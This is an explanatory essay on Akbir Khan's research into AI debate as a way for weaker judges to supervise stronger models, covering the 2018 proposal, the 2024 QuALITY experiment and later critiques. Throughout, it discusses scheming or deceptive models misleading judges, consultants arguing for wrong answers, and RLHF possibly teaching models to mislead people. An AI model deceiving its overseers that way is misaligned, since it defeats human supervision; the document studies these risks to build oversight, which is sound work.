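# Akbir Khan's case for AI debate as a way to supervise stronger models

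## What problem does Khan want debate to solve, and where did the idea come from?

Akbir Khan, an AI alignment researcher, believes that when two copies of a strong AI model argue for opposing answers to a question, a weaker judge can tell which answer is right. If so, people could keep supervising AI systems even after those systems know more than people do.

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, and the procedure Khan favours for it is called debate, with a person or a less capable model as the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* while at OpenAI, when language models were still too weak to try it on. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had large language models (LLMs) do the debating, and found that judges got more questions right with a debate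 to read than without one. The paper won a Best Paper award at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

Khan earlier wrote about a related subject, the behaviour of many AI systems that learn alongside one another. In November 2021 he argued, in *why we need prosocial agents*, that powerful AI would probably arrive as many competing systems that keep learning after release, and that the selfish ones would exploit the cooperative ones. He wanted researchers to build "prosocial" agents, which look for cooperative outcomes but do not put up with exploitation. In June 2022 he published a longer post, written as a "semi-adversarial collaboration" with Robert Kirk, on why solving alignment for a single system would leave a second set of problems open. He compared a newly released AI to a child starting school, whose parents can check every evening what the child has learnt,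 but who shares a class with many other children. Similarly, a nearly aligned system may pick up bad habits by copying a more successful one, without anyone retraining it.

Competition between agents is mostly a danger in these posts, whereas debate depends on it, so the two lines of work fit together a little awkwardly. Khan connects them in his biography at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, where he writes that he approaches the supervision of advanced AI "primarily in the setting of multi-agent learning". The biography is undated but mentions the 2024 award. It lists him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and as a doctoral candidate at University College London (UCL) under Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette, both co-authors of the debate paper. Khan also called himself "dumbest overseer at @anthropic" on his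 profile on the social network Bluesky. The profile shows activity up to May 2025, which is the latest dated evidence of his position at Anthropic.

### Supervision without correct answers

Khan starts from the way developers train chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only as well as the people can judge. Khan began his ICML talk on the debate paper with AI systems overtaking human scores on one benchmark after another, then compared training in 2018 with how he expected it to look in 2030. By then, he said, models would be better than human experts, "capable but not necessarily aligned", and there would be no ground truth labels.

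Developers train and grade models using ground truth labels, which record the correct answers. Someone has to know the answer to write the label. If even the best-informed person available cannot tell which of two answers is right, hiring more annotators does not help, and training on their guesses may teach a model to produce whatever looks right to them.

Scalable oversight is supervision that stays reliable when AI systems know more or can do more than their supervisors. Khan took his account of it from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. He described the goal of scalable oversight as enabling non-experts to oversee a model as well as experts can.

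Researchers can already test a supervision method on the many tasks where a model does better than most people but no better than a specialist, though they can't grade it on questions that no human can answer. Non-experts attempt such a task using the model and the method under test, and the experimenter grades their work against specialists' answers that they haven't seen. The method passes if the non-experts are about as accurate as the specialists. Alignment researchers call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. A pass is indirect evidence, since the method might still fail where no specialist can grade the answers.

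The debate paper follows the same plan with a shortcut. Its "experts" were debating models whose only advantage over the "non-expert" judges was access to a story the judges could not read. The goal was for the judges to be as accurate as someone who had the story.

### The 2018 proposal

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, where Paul Christiano was already looking for ways to break hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly. "Debate became a variant of that scheme," Irving told Quanta Magazine in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. Irving and Christiano wrote their paper on debate with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

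Irving and colleagues reasoned from how hard a task is to supervise. Some tasks people can demonstrate, and a model can imitate them. Others they cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. Harder still are answers with a flaw too subtle for a person to spot. A second model could point the flaw out, but then the criticism may itself be wrong in a way the person cannot see, and a further criticism has to expose that. Debate is where this regress leads. In its simplest form it runs like this:

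1. Two agents, which may be copies of one model, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They are free to give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

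Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement rebuts the one before it, and an agent that changes its answer halfway ("Wait, no...Hawaii!") loses because it has failed to defend its original answer. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate between strong players follows a single path through it, and the judge only has to be able to settle the point where that path ends.

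The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which the three authors treated as an empirical matter that could turn out differently in different settings. They hoped that, if the claim holds, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone). They also hoped that self-play, the method by which AlphaZero learnt Go by playing against itself, would bring training close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting agents would be about as capable as ones trained with no safety measures. The proposal uses debate to train the model, which can afterwards answer questions without an opponent or a judge.

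They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H to see which questions a limited judge could decide. H runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a model can give H a proposed solution x to check, the class grows to NP, the questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) returns yes?" If an opponent can then reply with y, the question becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which is true when some opening statement survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets H decide everything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

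Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to about a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob again points out the part with the wrong count, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract, then check whether that number is prime. If Bob is competent, Alice's best strategy is to give the true count at the start.

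The authors offered the result as an analogy and did not expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and that the argument covered only deterministic systems. They designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. These protocols also cover systems that behave randomly. Theoretical work on debate continued in 2026, when a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute produced *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

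### The digit experiment

In 2018 no language model was good enough to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In their words, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more", and Khan's experiment later made the same substitution.

The judge was a small neural network that they had trained to identify a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of its ink. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both announced their digits at the start. They then took turns revealing one pixel each. They could not misreport a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The judge scored both digits on the revealed pixels,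 and the player whose digit scored higher won. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

About half of that gain in the six-pixel game, and more than two thirds in the four-pixel game, depended on making the liar commit to one wrong digit. In a second version, the liar announced nothing and won whenever the judge named any wrong digit. The honest player's win rate then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, which was still better than with random pixels. The lies that succeeded clustered on 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was fairly easy, for instance, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

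A search algorithm chose the debaters' moves by trying thousands of continuations against the judge itself, so the result approximates perfect play in a very small game. No model was trained to debate. The paper also describes an informal version in which people debated whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. It reports that lying was extremely difficult, but leaves a proper trial to others.

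Neither game addresses their main worry, which was about human judges. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a false claim that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the judge might not know what most of the words mean, and the debaters would have to keep going until they reached an inference simple enough for a layperson to check. The paper suggested training judges, selecting the better ones and using panels, but said that only experiments could show whether people are good enough.

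### How Khan's version differs

The 2018 judge also sees the whole exchange, but only has to rule on one small claim. The debaters have narrowed their dispute to that claim by the end, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Khan and colleagues dropped the requirement to narrow the dispute. Their debates run for a fixed number of rounds, and the judge reads the full transcript and picks the answer with the better case overall. They acknowledged that the original protocol is stricter, and described their own as inspired by it but "operationalised differently".

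The looser format is far easier to run with language models, because they don't have to find the one decisive sub-claim. But the PSPACE argument gives it little direct support, since that argument depends on perfect play and a final point that the judge can decide without error. Only experiments can show whether a judge can weigh a whole transcript of competing arguments and reach the truth.

Khan and colleagues also assigned the answers, so one debater always argued for a wrong one. Irving and colleagues wanted agents in the full game to choose their own answers, partly to avoid training a model to deceive. Khan's debaters made their statements simultaneously. He and his co-authors sampled several arguments and kept the most persuasive, rather than training the models on the game. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, co-author Bowman described Anthropic's research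 on AI debate as a "fork" of the older ideas.

### Khan's public statements on debate

Khan has said little about debate under his own name. The 2024 paper is the fullest source and the only one with data, but it has ten authors. Its contributions statement says Khan led the project and took part in every component, while Laura Ruis led the writing, so he put his name to the arguments but the phrasing may not be his. The slides from ICML are better evidence of what he chose to stress, though they consist of headings and short claims with hardly any reasoning. A few forum comments give his own words on particular points. The published outline of a 2024 podcast interview lists debate, scalable oversight, deceptive alignment (a model feigning good behaviour during training), open-ended AI systems and cultural evolution, but doesn't give his positions on them. The posts of 2021 and 2022 show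 his interest in competing agents. He is also one of more than forty authors of a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, but no particular view in it can safely be credited to him. His Bluesky posts up to May 2025 contain no argument for debate. The nearest is a remark from that March supporting AI control, which means containing models that may be untrustworthy. He called it complementary to alignment and practical enough to start on now.

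## Why does Khan think arguing models can help a weaker judge?

Khan's slides for the ICML talk give three one-line reasons: debates are fair, it is hard to lie to a copy of yourself, and judging a debate is easier than arguing one. These are in the backup slides, after the thank-you slide, so he may never have presented them. Most of the reasoning behind them is in the debate paper and the 2018 proposal. Khan's fullest argument in his own words is a March 2024 comment on *Open consultancy*, a post in which the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asks whether two opposed advisers are better than one.

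### Debates are fair

Khan and colleagues tried to make the two debaters as alike as possible. Both were copies of one model, with the same story to quote from, nearly identical instructions and the same limit of 150 words a turn. They wrote simultaneously, so neither could reply to the other's final argument. Model judges tend to favour whichever debater appears in a certain position, so the judges ruled on each debate twice, with the order swapped. The main remaining difference between the debaters was the answer each had to defend.

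Irving and colleagues warned that a much stronger debater may be able to lie in ways its opponent cannot refute. Using the same model for both debaters removes that worry. Speaking order can also affect the result. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues found that when one model could read its opponent's argument before replying, the judge significantly favoured the model that spoke second.

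Even when two debaters are equally skilled, one may have an easier answer to defend. A wrong answer that fits the judge's expectations may be easier to defend than a surprising true one. Khan and colleagues allowed for this when they ranked debaters, by having each argue both sides and averaging the results. That makes the ranking fair, but it doesn't help a judge faced with a tempting wrong answer. Equal skill prevents a lie from winning just because its defender is the better debater, but it doesn't give the truth an advantage, so the argument for debate needs something more.

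### It is hard to lie to a copy of yourself

Debate also helps because each debater faces a copy of itself, which has the same information it does. If one debater invents an event in the story, its opponent has read the same story and can point out that the event never happened. Irving and colleagues considered letting each debater see the other's activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output) from earlier turns. They thought this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute".

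Discovering a lie is different from refuting it, because the liar is trying to fool the judge, not its copy. The copy has to explain the lie in terms the judge can follow, and the judge has to believe the explanation. The copy also has to argue to win. Roger noted that models on opposite sides won't necessarily try to beat each other, because training only strengthens successful moves that a model has already tried. If both hold back their best arguments, they might never learn to use them. There is also no lie to catch if both copies believe the same falsehood.

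Carro and colleagues tested whether models argue less persuasively against their own beliefs. They asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, discarded every question on which any model changed its view when the question was reworded, and had the models debate the remaining 145. The models were more persuasive when they defended their stated beliefs, but a separate model that compared pairs of their arguments rated the ones against those beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. The result gives some support to the idea that insincerity is a handicap. However, the questions had no agreed right answers, so the study can't show that the handicap leads judges to the truth. A model that sincerely believes a wrong answer also wouldn't have the handicap.

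### Judging a debate is easier than arguing one

A debater has to find the evidence, build a case and anticipate the reply, while the judge only has to compare the two cases. Irving and colleagues compared the judge to an amateur Go player watching two professionals. The amateur could not have found the moves, but can count the score at the end and see who won. They also relied on this difference to save human time, since a model that predicts the judge's verdicts could be less capable than the debaters.

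Researchers distinguish three abilities: generation (producing an answer), discrimination (telling whether an answer is good) and critique (saying what is wrong with it). In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) devised a way to compare them on one scale. They had a model write two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. The improvement over a single answer is the generator-discriminator gap. They then chose between the answers by how serious the model's written criticisms were, with people deciding whether each criticism was valid. The improvement from this method is the generator-critique gap.

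Both gaps were positive except on tasks that the models could not do at all, which is encouraging for debate. But on summarising one aspect of a text, choosing by the model's own rating worked better than choosing by its criticisms, and larger models did not close the difference. So the models seemed to recognise some flaws that they did not put into words, and a debater that does this is of little use to a judge. Choosing by criticisms worked better on addition problems and a reading-comprehension test, so the size and direction of the difference depend on the task.

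More recently, *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check the steps of their own solutions to open-ended math problems, and all three were better at checking steps than at getting them right in the first place. Checking isn't easier for every kind of question, though. When a question has many acceptable answers, producing one can be easier than deciding whether a borderline answer qualifies. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to a large dartboard, which is easy to hit but whose exact edge may be hard to draw. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of how to solve climate change, where checking a proposal may raise economic questions as hard as the original one.

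Khan's judge is weaker than his debaters, so judging an answer has to be easier than producing one by enough to make up for the difference in ability, and not just somewhat easier for the same model.

### One adviser or two

These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for a randomly assigned answer. The judge questions the model and decides whether to believe it. Roger thought this was too weak a comparison. In his version, open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for, and training rewards it according to how likely the judge thinks that answer is to be right. After training, people use the model's answer without a judge.

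Roger wanted this to work even with a scheming model, one that would mislead people if it could. A model that wants the highest reward has to argue for the truth, whatever its other aims, if its best case for the correct answer is more convincing than its best case for the incorrect one.

He also described situations in which open consultancy would beat debate. If the judge's impressions are very noisy and correct arguments are only slightly more convincing on average, the wrong side wins nearly half of debates, because each debate compares one noisy impression with another. For example, if correct arguments average a tenth of a standard deviation above zero and incorrect ones a tenth below, the right side wins only about 56% of the time. A consultant can't predict the noise, so its best policy is to pick the correct side every time. Roger also pointed out that a model with an assigned answer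 has little reason to work through a long calculation honestly, since the result would count against it half the time.

Khan objected that c_c and c_i are not fixed properties of the arguments, because how convincing an argument is depends on the judge and on whether the judge hears it alone or next to a rebuttal. For example, he said he could write one plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational (a ratio of two whole numbers) and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who heard either alone might accept it. Khan said "it's the comparative analysis doing the work" in debate, where the judge can choose only one of the two arguments.

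Khan did not write the arguments out, but the debate might go like this. One debater says that the square root of 3 is rational because it equals 1.732, which is 1732/1000, a ratio of whole numbers. The other debater asks the judge to square 1.732 on a calculator. The result is 2.999824, so 1.732 is only an approximation. The judge still hasn't seen a proof that no other fraction works, but the only argument for "rational" has failed. Roger's noise example assumed that hearing two arguments together doesn't change how convincing each one is. Roger called that assumption somewhat unrealistic, and Khan replied that the comparison with debate was no longer fair if the arguments couldn't affect each other.

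Khan put the contrast between debate and consultancy in symbols. If d_c and d_i are the chances that the correct and incorrect sides win a debate, then d_c + d_i = 1, because the judge has to pick one. In consultancy, the corresponding sum, c_c + c_i, doesn't have to equal 1. Khan called it "unbounded", although it can't exceed 2 if both numbers are probabilities.

As an invented example, suppose each consultant convinces the judge 80% of the time, whether its answer is right or wrong. The judge is then right 80% of the time when the consultant has the correct answer and 20% of the time when it has the wrong one. Half the consultants have the correct answer, so the judge's accuracy is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin. In debate, the judge's accuracy is the correct side's win rate, d_c, which can't be calculated from the 80% figures.

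A judge could be right much more often in a debate than with a lone consultant. For example, a judge might score arguments out of 100 and believe any lone consultant who scores above 50. If the correct argument scores 70 and the false one 60, the judge would believe either consultant, and so be right half the time, but would pick the correct argument every time when comparing the two side by side. A judge who hears only one argument has to know how convincing a correct argument should be, while a judge in a debate only has to compare the two. If the scores were swapped, consultancy would still be right half the time, but debate would be wrong every time. That d_c and d_i sum to 1 is therefore not evidence for debate, since they would also sum to 1 for a judge who always chose the liar. Debate helps only if the correct argument is already stronger or the rebuttals make it stronger.

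### What Roger conceded

Khan also complained that nothing guarantees that c_c is greater than c_i when a non-expert hears only one side. If the false answer is more convincing, he wrote, a scheming consultant would take every chance to mislead, and ordinary consultancy would do better than the open version. His comment gives the condition for this as c_i < c_c, but he must have meant c_i > c_c, because he had just said that the first case was no problem for either method. If c_c is 60% and c_i is 80% (again, invented figures), the judge in ordinary consultancy is right (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 40% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant would always choose to argue for the wrong answer.

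He is right about this case, and Roger's post had already allowed for it. Roger said that anyone who knew a question was of this kind should toss a coin instead of asking an AI. That advice depends on recognizing such questions, and Roger maintained in his reply that people should be able to. Carro and colleagues give some reason to worry. They told models about a judge whose outlook clashed with the models' own views, then let the models choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. However, they had not been trained to be convincing, and the questions had no correct answers, so the models were not abandoning a correct answer to please the judge.

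Roger agreed that debate would probably work better than open consultancy for very smart AIs, largely because interactions between arguments are often important. But he thought it was unclear when and on which tasks this starts to matter, and called it "an empirical question". He also doubted that judges need to be well calibrated, meaning they are right about 70% of the time when they report 70% confidence. He cared about whether the final answer was right.

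That seems a fair reply to the strongest version of Khan's claim, that the advantage of truth "has no grounding in consultancy". Roger could point to Khan's own experiment, where consultants were more convincing when they argued for the correct answer. But another commenter, who had also worked on debate experiments, helped Khan's case by pointing out that a model trained by debate could also choose the answer it predicts will win. Open consultancy should therefore be compared with an equally open form of debate, and Roger accepted that debate training would bring the same benefit. He also agreed with the commenter that random assignment makes sense for measuring how much the judge learns from each method.

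Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have since run a comparison close to the one Roger wanted, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A model proposed a solution to a programming or logic puzzle and argued for it to a judge. In the debate version, a critic, free to agree or disagree, also addressed the judge. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken.

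The result comes from only five pairings, but it supports Khan's view that the protocol changes how a judge treats an argument. It also shows that the change can be for the worse. Khan expected much of the benefit to come from the experts answering each other, but removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the effect came from a single independent criticism. No models were trained in this setting, and rebuttals might matter more when models learn from the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models through debate, and judges stayed accurate, whereas their accuracy collapsed when models were trained on one-sided AI feedback.

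## What did Khan's experiment find, and how far does it reach?

Nearly all of Khan's evidence for debate comes from the 2024 experiment, in which Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a science-fiction story and hid it from the judge.

### How the debates worked

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset based on long texts. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the judges were unlikely to have read them, and a typical one is about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. QuALITY gives four possible answers to each question, and the researchers kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. They also removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy. For each remaining question, every reader with unlimited time had found the right answer, but fewer than half of those with only 45 seconds to look at the story had found it.

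Each debate lasted three rounds. The debaters made their cases in the first, criticised each other in the second and answered the criticism in the third. A consultant could write 300 words a turn, twice a debater's limit, so that judges had about the same amount to read under either protocol.

The judge couldn't look anything up in the story, so a program searched it for the exact words of each debater's quotations, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Judges saw each quotation marked as verified or unverified and were told to trust only the verified ones. In early tests, model judges believed both kinds equally, so the researchers rewrote the instructions. A dishonest debater could still quote selectively, much as the liar in the 2018 digit game could reveal misleading pixels, but it could not pass off an invented quotation as genuine.

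### How the researchers made debaters more persuasive, and measured it

The researchers mostly used best-of-N sampling to get debaters of different strengths. At each turn, the debater wrote N arguments. Another model, which couldn't see the story, read each argument next to a stock reply from the opponent and estimated how likely it was to choose the debater's answer. The researchers kept the argument with the highest estimate.

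In one debate, for example, the question was what the narrator, Corrigan, thinks of a man named Ildwar Gorb. One candidate argument quoted Corrigan's remark that he draws the line at "getting bilked myself". The rating model gave it a 99.98% chance of winning, compared with about 95% for another candidate. The strongest debaters in the main results chose from 16 arguments per turn, and choosing from 32 brought no further gain.

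The researchers then held a tournament for 20 debaters, which they made from four models by varying the amount of sampling and having some debaters revise their arguments after criticism. They used a Swiss system, in which each round pairs players with similar records who haven't yet met. The four rounds took 40 matches, compared with the 190 needed to pair everyone with everyone. Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters argued both sides of every question.

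From the win rates, the researchers calculated Elo ratings. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The formula predicts that two debaters with equal ratings each win 50% of their debates. Claude 2.1 without any sampling is rated zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, averaged over three model judges, and Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had 79, so the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo wins about 59% of debates between them.

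The main advantage of these ratings for Khan's purpose is that nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate them. Developers could measure persuasiveness, and try to increase it, on questions that no human can answer. Models sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which made the judge's job trivial and raised accuracy. The ratings guard against this misleading success because a debater that concedes loses the debate, which lowers its rating.

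### How accurate were the judges?

The table shows how often judges chose the right answer. The debaters, consultants and model judge were all GPT-4-Turbo, but only the debaters and consultants used best-of-16 sampling.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy. The unaided model scored about that, which suggests that it had not memorised the stories. Debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between having no help and reading the story, while consultancy barely helped. There is no exact ceiling for people, but readers in the original QuALITY study scored 89% on its hard questions with the text in front of them. The researchers expected people to score higher than that on the questions selected for the experiment.

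Debate helped strong model judges more than weak ones. Dan Valentine, who shared lead authorship with Khan and John Hughes, later wrote that debate only slightly helped Claude 2.1 as a judge and had no clear effect for GPT-3.5. But on a larger set of 400 questions, debate beat consultancy for every model judge, though stronger judges still gained more.

For the human trial, the researchers recruited 30 people and kept the 21 who best agreed with other judges and wrote good explanations. They didn't select for accuracy because that would have required the correct answers. In the final test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, which is a small sample of questions however many people answer each one. Including earlier rounds, the study collected 6,476 verdicts. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001), but it only just reached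 the usual threshold for statistical significance when they could also ask questions (p = 0.048).

Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to human accuracy and made model judges slightly worse. This surprised the researchers, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is unclear. Longer debates did not help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got noticeably worse after that. This seems to conflict with the 2018 theory, in which each extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions, but that theory assumed perfect play, and these debaters were far from perfect. Human judges usually got a debate wrong because the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of their errors.

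Human judges also had a fair idea of when to trust their verdicts. They reported their confidence each time, and when the researchers discarded every verdict below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on those was 94%. That implies judges were right on about 77% of the rest. People could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the other questions for further checking. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question also raised accuracy in debates, to between 95% and 98%.

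### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

The paper's central finding is that when two copies of the same model debated, the judge was more accurate if that model had a higher rating. The researchers tested this on questions that weren't used in the tournament, and it held for three model judges.

The Elo formula shows what this requires. Suppose a debater has one rating when it argues for correct answers and another when it argues for incorrect ones. If the first is 100 points higher, and the debater faces a copy of itself, the copy arguing for the correct answer should win 64% of the time. With a gap of 200 points it should win 76%, and with 400 points 91%. (These gaps are arithmetic examples, not results from the paper.) The judge is right whenever the correct side wins, so these win rates are also the judge's accuracy.

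The judge's accuracy depends on the gap between a debater's rating when it defends correct answers and its rating when it defends incorrect ones. If best-of-N had added 100 points to both ratings, the debater would have beaten more opponents, but the judge would have been no more accurate. If it had raised the rating for incorrect answers more, accuracy would have fallen. Khan and colleagues found that the gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. More persuasive models had become better at defending both kinds of answer, but had improved more at defending correct ones.

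There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The same model selected the arguments and served as the main judge, and when the researchers used a different version of GPT-4 to select them, accuracy fell and was less closely linked to debater skill. There is also much less evidence from human judges. People were less accurate when judging two weaker debaters than when judging GPT-4-Turbo, as expected, but their accuracy was very similar for the two weaker debaters, whose ratings were 139 points apart. Those ratings came from model judges, and people seem to find different things persuasive. Khan and colleagues described the overall trend as only "weak evidence" that ideal debaters would bring out the truth.

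### More persuasive consultants, less accurate judges

Judges working with consultants, by contrast, became less accurate as the consultants convinced them more often, because best-of-N sampling improved arguments for incorrect answers more than arguments for correct ones. The researchers suggested that the models already argued well for correct answers, so sampling had more room to improve their arguments for incorrect ones.

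Some of this decline is built into the consultancy protocol, because a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50%, a limit that debate doesn't have.

The AI judge also accepted consultants' answers too readily. In *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Julian Michael praised the study but said that its judge was "way too exploitable by consultancy" and accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If that figure applied to the run with 54% accuracy, the judge would have accepted 94% of consultants' right answers and 86% of their wrong ones. A less easily persuaded judge might have done much better, so debate's 22-point lead over consultancy among model judges probably exaggerates the benefit of having an opponent. The 10-point lead among human judges is a better guide to that benefit. Michael added that in follow-up work with a better-calibrated judge, debate still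 became more accurate as debaters improved.

Khan also co-authored a study in which ordinary training on human feedback appeared to have a similar effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that this training made people approve of a model's answers more often, although the answers were barely more correct. People also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on QuALITY and 18 on programming problems.

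That result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training had cut the QuALITY stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story. With full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy to 72%. They re-ran only one of the original study's three set-ups and did not repeat the human trial, and they still think the underlying risk is real. But the original study is weak support for the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead.

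### How much depends on the quotations?

The judge's accuracy in these debates depends heavily on the quotation checker. Using a GPT-4-Turbo judge, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest when debaters could argue but not quote, higher when they could do both, and highest when they could only quote. Letting debaters explain their quotations made the judge less accurate because it helped the side with the wrong answer more. The researchers kept the arguments anyway, since people find them more natural to read.

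This complicates the case for debate a little. Khan argues that a judge can compare two cases and see which is better, but here the judge did best with the least argument. The opponent was still useful in the quotation-only version, since it could quote passages that the other side had left out. Human judges also seem to have relied on quotations. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire during the trial, 81% said they mostly went by them.

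The researchers acknowledged that without a checker, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. They expected useful forms of debate to rest on evidence that a judge can verify, such as experimental data in physics or simulations in mathematics. Some important questions may not have such evidence. Even in these stories, some correct answers were only implied by the text, and about a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in debates involved an answer that was hard to support with a quotation. A story is also short enough to search in full, whereas a model debating a scientific question might have to quote from thousands of papers, or rely on knowledge that it picked up in training and cannot cite.

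### One kind of task, after several failures

All the successful debates were about questions on short stories, each with one clearly correct answer. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the results might not carry over to questions where the answer is "very gray". Irving was concerned that debaters can be better than a judge in many ways, while in the story debates they only had more information. A task such as wiring a house might involve a different kind of advantage.

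Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* repeated the experiment on a small scale, without selecting for persuasive arguments. Debate again beat both a single consultant and no help. This makes the basic result more credible, but Fleming also used short stories.

An appendix to the paper describes the tasks that the researchers tried without success before they settled on stories. In one, GPT-4 debated itself and then judged the debate, with no hidden information. This was less accurate than asking GPT-4 directly on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. GPT-4 already answered most of the benchmark questions correctly, and Valentine thought that the debate mainly added noise to its decisions. The researchers then tried GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%, but the debaters didn't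 know enough to make a good case for either answer.

Another failure matters more for Khan's argument because the setup was close to the situation debate is meant for. The researchers had GPT-4 debate in front of Claude 2, a weaker model, again with nothing hidden. Claude 2 did no better with the debates than without them. The researchers suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models. Valentine did not consider the failures strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on them and had not trained any models. That seems reasonable, but the positive result still comes from a task the researchers chose partly because debate worked on it.

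### Did the title and abstract claim too much?

Readers on the AI Alignment Forum raised this when the paper came out in February 2024. One of them, whom Valentine addressed as Ryan, liked the paper but thought its abstract overstated the results. The abstract said that debate "consistently helps" judges answer questions, but didn't say that this result came from one dataset, where the debaters had a text that the judges, otherwise similar to them, lacked. He wanted readers to understand that the researchers had found a case where debate works, rather than picked an interesting task and then seen debate succeed on it.

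Valentine agreed that the abstract needed more caveats and promised to add them. He also noted that the link between persuasiveness and accuracy "was only tested in QuALITY", and said he would like someone to test it on other datasets. That July, Khan and colleagues posted a fourth version of the paper, whose abstract names the QuALITY task and describes the judges as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters.

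The title stayed the same. Another reader had asked for "led" instead of "leads", worried that people working on AI policy would take the title for a general law. Someone else replied that titles have to be short and that the abstract was the real problem. The critic of the title has a point, though, because greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate in the paper's own consultancy experiments. Khan was more careful in part of his ICML talk, where he called debate suitable for the hidden-information setting in QuALITY, but he stated the link between persuasiveness and accuracy without that restriction.

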